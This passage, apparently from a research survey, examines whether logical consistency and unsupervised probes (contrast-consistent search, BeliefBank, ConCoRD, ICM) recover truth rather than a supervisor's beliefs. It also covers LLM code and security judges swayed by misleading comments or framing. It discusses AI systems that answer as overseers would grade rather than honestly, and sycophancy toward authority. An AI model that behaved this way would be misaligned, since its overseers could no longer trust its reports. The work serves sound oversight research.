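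Entailment can also add errors when most of the linked labels are wrong. Suppose the rater accepts three misconceptions but rejects a false claim that each of them entails. To be consistent, the student must either reject all three misconceptions or accept the false claim. Accepting the claim contradicts one of the rater's labels instead of three, so the student ends up with four errors where the rater had three.

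### The Great Wall from the Moon

Many people believe that the Great Wall of China can be seen from the Moon with the naked eye. The Wall is about 10 metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 km away, so the Wall's width covers an angle of

10 / 384,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ radians.

A person with normal eyesight can make out details down to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ radians, so the Wall is more than 10,000 times too narrow. At that distance, the smallest visible detail would be about 115 km across.

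The claim about the Wall thus entails that an unaided eye can resolve 10 metres at 384,000 km. A rater with no feeling for such distances may not be able to judge this, but an equivalent claim is easier. A human hair about a tenth of a millimetre thick covers the same angle from 3.8 km away, so people should also be able to see a single hair at that distance. Someone who accepts the claim about the Wall may well reject this one. Entailment then links a claim the rater labels wrongly to one they label correctly, which rewording the original claim might never do.

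The entailment holds only with some background premises:

- The Wall is about 10 metres wide, and the Moon is about 384,000 km away.
- Seeing the Wall requires resolving its width. Stars cover far smaller angles and are still visible, but they give off light. People can also detect a long dark line, such as a wire against the sky, when it is much too thin for them to resolve. Even if this made the limit a hundred times finer, the Wall would be about a hundred times too narrow.
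- Nothing else, such as a telescope or a wide shadow, makes the Wall visible.

If the consequence is false, it follows only that the claim or one of these premises is false. A student could keep the myth and conclude that the Wall is over 100 km wide. It would then disagree with the rater once, just as it would if it gave up the myth. To decide which to reject, the student needs other claims that support the premises, such as measurements of the Wall and everyday facts about what people can see from a distance.

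The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains has similar consequences. It implies that damage to most parts of the brain should do no harm, and a rater who knows what a stroke can do may reject that implication. The inference relies on the unstated premise that losing unused tissue makes no difference.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods use negation without any labels from a supervisor. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction in a model's activations. It works as follows:

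1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

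The training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero to favour confident outputs. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

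If we swap the two probabilities, so that p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.9, the loss is again 0.05. So the method can sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues score both ways of labelling the groups and report the higher accuracy, which uses the true labels to make one binary choice for each test set.

They suggest that conjunctions could show which group of claims is true without using labels. If we join one claim from each group with "and", the result is false because one half is false, so the group it falls into is the false one. Negation links alone can't show this, because they still hold when every label is reversed. Conjunctions could, because they entail each of their parts, and entailment does not treat true and false symmetrically. A supervisor who is right about most easy claims could also show which group is true.

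Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these datasets, the search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the fall, and the result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears.

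The search doesn't use the supervisor's labels, so it can't copy the supervisor's mistakes. But features other than truth can satisfy the same loss, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

It also relies on a direction that separates true from false for both affirmative and negated claims. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes for Mistral-7B generalised to negated statements on four topics but barely did so on a fifth. They also generalised from simple statements to conjunctions and disjunctions, and more capable models gave better results.

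### Changing the answers that clash

Another approach is to collect a model's answers, write down the logical rules that connect them, and change the answers that fit worst. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) did this with a question-answering model called Macaw. Macaw's raw answers serve as pseudolabels, and a solver corrects them.

Every answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and every rule has a penalty for breaking it. The solver looks for the truth values that minimize

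total weight of changed answers + total penalty for broken rules.

Finding the set of answers with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient solvers exist. In one case, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose rejecting an answer adds a penalty of 0.8 and breaking a rule adds 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, for a total of 1. Rejecting "plant" adds 0.8, and because every tree is a plant, the solver must also reject "tree" or break another rule, so the total is at least 1.6. Rejecting only "vertebrate" gives a total of 0.8, and this is the change the solver made.

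Kassner and colleagues used 2,612 rules and 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted. The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8% and the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5% to 96.0%.

Macaw's mistakes suited this method particularly well. It accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. Its mistakes were therefore mostly false claims, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", surrounded by true ones it had correctly accepted. Exclusion rules are good at removing such mistakes. The test also favours the solver, because the researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the rest using the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces.

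The solver can also spread errors. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but rats have tails and catch mice, and the solver had weak backward rules that infer an animal from such properties. Together these rules outweighed Macaw's answer, and the solver concluded that a rat is a cat. The backward rules are meant to discourage the solver from rejecting every claim, which would break no implication.

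#### Estimating the rules

Writing rules by hand limits the method to subjects that somebody has already organized. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that estimates them instead. ConCoRD runs a natural language inference model, which is trained to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, on each ordered pair of answers. It then discards links below a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a MaxSAT solver.

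The table gives results for two sizes of Macaw on the same kind of facts about animals and plants. Its raw scores are higher than those of Kassner and colleagues because the set-ups differ.

| Model | F1, raw answers | F1, hand-written rules | F1, estimated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 83.1% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Macaw-3B | 85.5% | 90.5% | 93.1% |

The estimated rules did better than the hand-written ones, which surprised the researchers. The inference model may have found links missing from the hand-written list, and the confidence threshold may have removed rules with exceptions. Macaw-Large scored 82.7% with entailments alone, slightly below its raw answers, and 89.2% with contradictions alone. Entailments were more useful than contradictions for Macaw-3B.

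Mitchell and colleagues also had to weaken the logic. Suppose a true claim has 20 consequences, of which the model accepts 18 and mistakenly rejects two, and the inference model gives each link a probability of 90%. Accepting the claim breaks two links, each of which multiplies its score by 0.1, giving 0.01. Rejecting the claim breaks none and scores 1, so two mistakes are enough to make the scoring favour rejecting a true claim.

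Their correction multiplies the score by √0.1 for each link if the claim is rejected, even though no link is broken. Rejecting the claim now scores 10⁻¹⁰, and accepting it still scores 0.01. This improved ConCoRD's results, but it treats true consequences as evidence for a claim. The myth about the Great Wall entails many truths, such as that the Wall exists and that people can see it from closer than the Moon. With enough such links, the correction would favour accepting the myth despite the one consequence that refutes it.

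### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combine simple logical rules with a second source of evidence, how well a model can predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = w × Σ ln P(label of x | x and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

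The sum runs over all examples, and P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label given the other labels in its prompt. Wen and colleagues call this part mutual predictability.

One illustration uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A comparison and its reverse must have opposite labels, so four labellings are logically consistent. Mutual predictability favours the one in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because it follows a single concept that the model already represents.

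The search builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example, preferably one with a logical link to an example that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.
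5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples so that the search can revise bad labels.

The search occasionally accepts a worse set of labels, which helps it escape from a poor start. The weight w was usually 50, so raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.51 adds as much to the score as removing a contradiction. Consistency therefore comes mainly from the explicit repair in step 3.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM produced. They used three standard datasets: GSM8K solutions to school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA answers about common misconceptions, and Alpaca comparisons of chatbot responses. A fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, which models do much better than people. The second column gives accuracy after training on each dataset's own labels. These are true labels except in Alpaca, where each label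 is one person's preference.

| Task | Dataset's labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

Five human annotators identified the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time on the test posts. Their labels contained no contradictions, so a consistency check would have revealed none of their errors. A student trained on ICM's labels was nearly 20 points more accurate than the annotators, but not by correcting their errors, since ICM uses no human labels.

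The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to a rater with misconceptions, but removing the logical rule made it only moderately worse. The rule, that two different answers to a question can't both be true, is also questionable for this dataset, because one of the questions asks for "some cities that get less rainfall than Boston", which has many right answers. On Alpaca, the rule was that a comparison and its reverse have opposite labels, and it was essential. Without it, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example, since such a set is perfectly predictable and nothing else excludes it.

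Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success. Mutual predictability resembles a learned neighbourhood, in which the model determines which examples are relevant to one another. But this restricts ICM to concepts already salient to the model.

They also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. In a related test, a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66% on two especially difficult sets of comparisons, while most of the other models, including those trained with ICM, were close to chance. This suggests that ICM may not help much with subtle bugs.

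### How many links are there, and who supplies them?

The animals and plants in Kassner and colleagues' dataset have about 147 facts each, and a taxonomy connects many of them. Most claims that people argue about have no such structure. Exclusions are easy to generate, since every wrong date for the fall of the Berlin Wall conflicts with the right one. But a consequence is useful only if the supervisor judges it differently from the original claim, and finding one may take ingenuity, as in the hair example.

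Every claim in a densely linked set can also be wrong. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) uses groups of related yes-or-no questions generated from a knowledge graph, and notes that a model may answer "no" to a whole group when every answer should be "yes". These answers may not conflict with each other, in which case a solver can't use the links within the group to find the errors.

If the supervisor supplies the links, the same misconception may affect those links. A rater attached to the claim about the Wall might insist that its great length makes it visible, and so deny that the hair is a fair comparison. A student can suggest consequences the rater would not have thought of, but then the student's judgement of entailment has to be reliable.

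Recent models are good at this but not fully reliable. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) pairs 350 simple logic questions with four reformulations of each. One type is the contrapositive, which replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last column counts a question only if the model answered both the original and all four reformulations correctly.

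| Model | Accuracy, original question | Consistency, negated question | Consistency, contrapositive | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The contrapositive matters here because it is the step used to refute a claim by showing that its consequence is false. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong every time. Such an answer would only remove a link between claims, which does less damage than reversing one. The questions come from templates and include their premises, whereas somebody has to supply the premises about the Wall.

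Noticing that a set of statements is contradictory can be harder. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on a map. GPT-4o recognized the contradiction in 15% of cases, and o4-mini in 99%.

### What happens when the links are wrong?

Among 1,000 claims there are 499,500 pairs, and most are unrelated. If an inference model wrongly links 1% of the unrelated pairs, it creates about 5,000 false links, twice the number of real links if each claim has five. ConCoRD reduces the number of false links by comparing only answers about the same animal, plant or picture and by discarding doubtful links, but this may also remove the unusual links that would correct a misconception.

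Background premises add another source of error. If an entailment depends on four premises, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four hold in about 81% of cases.

Random errors in the links may partly cancel out, but biased errors need not. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, cite evidence that language models judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether its conclusion is plausible. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) reports a similar confusion in ChatGPT, which sometimes rated two claims as inconsistent because one agreed with scientific knowledge and the other did not. This bias would remove the most valuable links. The claim about the hair refutes the myth because it is absurd, so a judge that rejects any entailment with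 an absurd conclusion will leave the myth in place.

Recent fact-checking systems use consistency in other ways that avoid some of these problems. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a model explain a claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false. An inference model estimates how much the two explanations contradict each other, and the method uses this to measure the reasoning's coherence. A model that knows Australia's capital will name Canberra under both assumptions. The method can expose guessing, but a model that firmly believes a misconception could also repeat it under both assumptions.

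Some language models still handle negation inconsistently. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

Chan and colleagues also object that, even when every link is valid, a true claim can entail a misleading one. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" entails "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%". If only the French tariffs are due to rise, the second sentence is true but misleading, since it suggests that other countries may be affected. A rater who counts misleading statements as untruthful can reasonably accept the first sentence and reject the second. A student that enforces the entailment would either accept the misleading sentence or reject the accurate one.

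## Does logical consistency pick out truth or merely a coherent belief?

Labels can satisfy every logical rule that connects them and still be wrong. Suppose a student labels each claim the way one particular rater would. The rater believes that people use only a tenth of their brains, so the student accepts that claim, rejects its negation, and accepts that healthy people carry a lot of brain tissue they never use. When asked about strokes, the rater may say that a stroke does harm only when it hits the active tenth. The student can accept that too, and all four labels are consistent with each other.

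Requiring a claim and its negation to have opposite labels rules out most wrong labellings but leaves many. Ten yes-or-no questions, each written as a claim and its negation, give 20 statements and 2²⁰ (about a million) possible true-or-false labellings. The requirement reduces these to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of which only one is entirely right. If the questions concern unrelated matters, entailment rules out none of the other 1,023.

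### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Contrast-consistent search is especially vulnerable to this problem because it uses no labels. Its loss is zero if, for every question, it assigns a probability of 1 to either the "Yes" or the "No" version and 0 to the other. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any feature dividing the questions into two groups can achieve zero loss.

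Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, depending, say, on whether the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two terms of the loss are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

This probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, and no probe can have a lower loss.

A further theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves a question's loss unchanged but reverses the answer. We can swap them for some questions and leave the others alone, so for every probe there is another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we like. (Farquhar and colleagues replace each probability p with 1 − p instead, which requires a small correction to the loss.)

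The theorems prove only that such solutions exist. A real probe is a weighted sum of activations and probably can't count letters. Training may also never find some of the solutions a probe could express. The solution training does find depends on what stands out most in the activations, which could be truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what probes learn, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 training runs produced a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, separated them almost perfectly.

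Random words like "banana" rarely appear in real data, so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. They may have found a simulated person's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

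In the most relevant experiment, worked examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer for the final text. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying fairly accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights, so a user could not have told from the method which kind it had produced.

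PCA remained accurate in this last experiment, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. The probes on that model clearly followed Alice's explicit opinion only when the text repeated it several times.

### More realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods under three conditions that real tasks might well involve: a prominent feature that competes with truth, training examples that nearly all have the same label, and questions with no true answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the competing features and compared several approaches:

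- Prompting asks the model directly. A bootstrapped version shows the model examples that it labelled itself, and repeats the process with the new labels. In earlier work this was about as accurate as prompting with labels from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), and much cheaper.
- Unsupervised probes use contrast-consistent search or PCA.
- An easy-to-hard probe learns from true labels on an easy task, here statements that one number is larger than another.
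- A combined probe minimizes the contrast-consistent loss on the hard task and the ordinary supervised loss on the easy one.
- Ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or principal components. The weights come from agreement among the probes or from their performance on the easy task.

The main task was to choose which of two solutions to a GSM8K school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues attached a distracting feature to one solution at random, so the feature did not indicate which was correct.

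| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentions that a professor gave this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

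The ordering fits the idea that a distraction does more harm the more it stands out. It is also a problem for our purposes, because an authority's opinion is the feature most like a supervisor's belief.

Two other datasets already contain competing features. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched that label better. When it was about factual correctness, the answers of every method except the PCA ensembles still matched political leaning better. Part of the reason may be that the model is too small to have learned whether many of the statements are true.

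Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. So the wording of the question often doesn't determine which feature a method finds.

Unbalanced training data cause trouble for a different reason. Before training, a preprocessing step subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did significantly worse with such a set. By the same reasoning, a set of only incorrect solutions should do equal damage, but with that set both methods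 did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and it means the explanation is incomplete.

Ensembles and easy labels sometimes helped, as with the PCA ensembles on LIAR, but no combination was reliable under any of the three conditions. These results somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". However, they did not fine-tune any model or test any weak-to-strong method. A student trained on a supervisor's labels has information that the tested methods lack, though it can also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

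### A taste for poems about the sun

A method can also fail because the desired concept barely stands out. Wen and colleagues designed such a case for ICM. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The model was certain to fail, as Wen and colleagues intended, because nobody had told it about this preference for the sun. Still, a model can rank poems consistently whether it always favours poems about the sun or always favours those with better rhymes. Code correctness can involve the same kind of hidden preference. If a user wants a search function to return the first match but the description asks for any match, a model can label every program consistently and still accept some that the user would reject. Factual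 questions are less vulnerable because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### Are there many features like truth?

Burns and colleagues, who introduced contrast-consistent search, argue that few other features in a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth. They offer some evidence that their probes find something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had learned only a quirk of the reviews should not have transferred so well.

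But on these datasets a competent person's answer is nearly always the true one, so transfer can't distinguish truth from "what a competent person would say". It is also doubtful that the probe's accuracy comes from enforcing consistency. PCA does not require the two probabilities to add up to 1, yet it averaged 70.1% in the same experiments, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. PCA does use the same pairs of "Yes" and "No" versions, so negation may be more useful for constructing the data than as a constraint on the probe.

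A more modest version of the argument is that the truth will have some rivals, but few enough to list, so a little extra information could identify it. If there were only eight candidates, for example, three yes-or-no facts could single one out. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be so short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing various superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Nobody has counted the candidates in a real model, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

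One proposed test uses questions that are too hard for people. A feature that represents human opinion should give no clear answer to them, while a feature that represents the model's own knowledge should give confident answers. The test still works when people share misconceptions, because a few hard questions are enough to identify the human-opinion feature, which we can then discard for every question. However, the test would not rule out a feature that represents the beliefs of a simulated crank, because that feature would also give confident answers to the hard questions.

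The test also needs confidence to be a sign of knowledge, and Canavan and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is. They mixed mathematics solutions with political statements that have no objective answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Their measure of relative confidence is

½ × variance of the mathematics scores ÷ variance of all scores, with the two sets weighted equally.

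Relative confidence is 0.5 if the political and mathematics scores have the same average and spread. It approaches 1 if the political scores cluster around the mathematics average, as they should when a method favours neither answer to a political question. Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 0.6, so their scores were about as confident on questions of value as on arithmetic.

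### Don't people contradict themselves?

If human beliefs are less coherent than the truth, stricter logical rules should help distinguish the two. For example, a rater who accepts that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon but denies that anyone could see a hair from 3.8 km away is inconsistent, because the first claim entails the second. A search that enforced this entailment would have to disagree with the rater on at least one of the claims.

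Consistency rules can only catch a mistake that breaks them, and mistakes often don't break simple rules. Annotators' guesses about blog authors, for example, were consistent but often wrong. Models also break stricter rules, such as the contrapositive, so a rule strict enough to exclude the rater's beliefs might also exclude the model's knowledge. It matters which of the two breaks more rules, but the experiments on blog authors and contrapositives did not measure that.

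There is some evidence that models represent truth and coherent belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that distinguishes claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false in that era's view. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe trained on true and false factual statements. But finding both directions required labels, so we can't infer which one an unlabelled search would find. The paper also cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

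### What a few trusted labels can rule out

Trusted labels are the most promising way to choose between consistent candidates. If a rival feature agrees with the truth on 95% of the questions we can check, independently each time, its chance of passing all 59 of 59 checks is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Alice's view of film reviews, which was random, would almost certainly fail within ten checks.

"What the supervisor would say" agrees with every label the supervisor gives. A thousand correct labels about cities and dates can rule out Alice, the professor and the political parties, but they fit the supervisor's beliefs as well as they fit the truth. To separate those two, we need a correct label for something the supervisor gets wrong, and it has to come from another source, such as running a program or measuring what an eye can resolve.

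Easy labels can still help if truth is the simplest or most prominent feature that fits them. This did not hold reliably in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues. Statements about which number is larger involve no professors or political parties, so training on them presumably did little to make the probe ignore either.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general limit on this approach. In their example, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check answers about those measurements but have no record of sunshine. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct receive the same feedback in training, but they can give different answers when asked whether the sun was shining.

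By the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, and it does not cover methods that choose between systems by examining their internal activations, though competing features are a problem for those methods.

Actions offer another check. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)* compares the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes. If a stated probability is the model's full belief, its action should carry no further information about the truth:

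action ⊥ truth, given the stated probability,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose a model gives a hundred claims a probability of 60% each and then bets on half of them. If the claims it bets on turn out to be true more often than the others, it is using knowledge that its stated probabilities leave out. The check requires knowing which claims were true, however, and a model that sincerely holds a misconception and acts on it will pass.

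Consistency can therefore narrow the set of candidate labellings, but it cannot determine which of the remaining ones is correct. The neighbourhood theories use the supervisor's own labels for that. The hundred negative film reviews in ten groups of ten have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and only 1,024 of them give all the reviews in each group the same label. Calling every review positive is as consistent as calling every review negative, and only the supervisor's mostly correct labels provide a reason to prefer the second.

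## Does the supervisor's mistake survive rewriting?

A label-preserving rewrite helps the student only when the supervisor judges it differently from the original. If a reviewer misses a bug in the original and in every rewrite, the faulty program has no correctly labelled neighbour.

### How many mistakes are within reach?

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 20% of a class of buggy programs, and only 40% of those wrongly approved programs have another version that the reviewer judges correctly. Even the full set of correctly labelled programs then has neighbours among only 40% of the mislabelled ones, so the expansion c is at most 0.4.

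For instance, suppose there are 100 buggy programs with eleven versions each, the original and ten rewrites. The reviewer misses the bug in all eleven versions of 12 programs and in just one version of each of the other 88. That is 132 + 88 = 220 mistakes in 1,100 examples, or 20%. A student that gives all versions of a program the same label, and otherwise fits the reviewer as closely as it can, labels the 88 programs buggy and the 12 bug-free. It disagrees with the reviewer on 88 examples (8%), correcting the reviewer's mistake in each, and is wrong on the other 132 (12%).

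The tighter bound of Lang and colleagues, with the non-robust share set to zero, gives the same figure:

c′ = 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.455

e ≤ (0.08 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.455 × 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.455 × 0.2) = 0.12.

So the bound is tight here. In general, if a share r of the mistakes is within reach, a student that corrects all of those and makes no new ones has an error of (1 − r)α. Adding more rewrites lowers this error only if some of them change the reviewer's verdict on the remaining programs.

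One correctly judged version may not be enough either, because the student overrides correct labels in the minority, as with the reviewer who caught only four buggy programs in each group of ten.

### Model judges and irrelevant changes

Language models often judge code in place of people, and researchers can easily show them several versions of a program. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 beginner competition problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one faulty solution per problem. The researchers removed all comments, then made changes that don't affect what the code does. The table shows how GPT-4o judged the Python solutions. The last column is the average of the two before it, calculated from the published results.

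| Change | Correct programs approved | Faulty programs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 72.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
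| One unused function added | 77.7% | 67.2% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o wrongly approves 36.9% of the faulty programs when they are unchanged, and 17.5% when comments describing the wrong task are added. It therefore rejects the commented version of at least 53% of the faulty programs it originally approved, which at first sight seems to support the neighbourhood theory.

But the same comments raise the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejects from 15.3% to 39.5%. Across all seven rows, the average stays within four points, while the individual columns move by up to 24. The changes mostly seem to make GPT-4o more or less willing to approve code, not better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The "correct code" comment had a similar effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising the share of correct programs it approved by 18.6 points and lowering the share of faulty programs it rejected by 15.4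 points.

A shift of this kind gives the student nothing to learn from. Suppose the judge scores how suspicious each program is and rejects those above a threshold, and a comment only moves the threshold. Each program has three versions: one with the "correct code" comment, one unchanged, and one with the misleading comments. The judge is most lenient on the first and strictest on the last, so the majority verdict always matches its verdict on the unchanged version. A student that learns one label per program from these versions still approves 36.9% of the faulty programs.

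Longer code and longer names also made judges more lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 63.5% of faulty Python programs, but only 46.7% after Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each. Random variable names of two or more letters also made it more likely to approve programs, and the effect grew with the length of the names. Asking it to write test cases before judging cut the average shift on faulty programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but also lowered its accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

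These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found the same pattern in eight models asked to find security vulnerabilities. They kept the code the same and changed the text around it. In one prompt they attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, and in another to a newly hired junior developer. In other prompts they described the task as a routine check or a search for threats, or said that an earlier scan had found the code safe or vulnerable.

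On average, the framing of the task shifted verdicts most (33.2%), followed by the earlier scan (23.5%) and the author's reputation (18.4%). The shares of vulnerable and safe functions that the models flagged moved by almost the same amount. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw, though the prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have made some flaws hard to describe. The effect was generally 1.3 to 2 times as strong for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about what the code does as for those with a recognizable surface pattern. So verdicts on subtle bugs are among the easiest to change, but a changed verdict is weak evidence that the model has found the bug.

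Some rewrites do more than shift a threshold. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tests two small models that write assertions, formal checks on how a hardware design should behave. Replacing the design's names with neutral ones raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, even though the model lost 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right, so renaming must have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. This may be because some of the original names were misleading and others were helpful. For the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Writing an assertion is a different task from judging a program, but renaming could also help a reviewer misled by a name.

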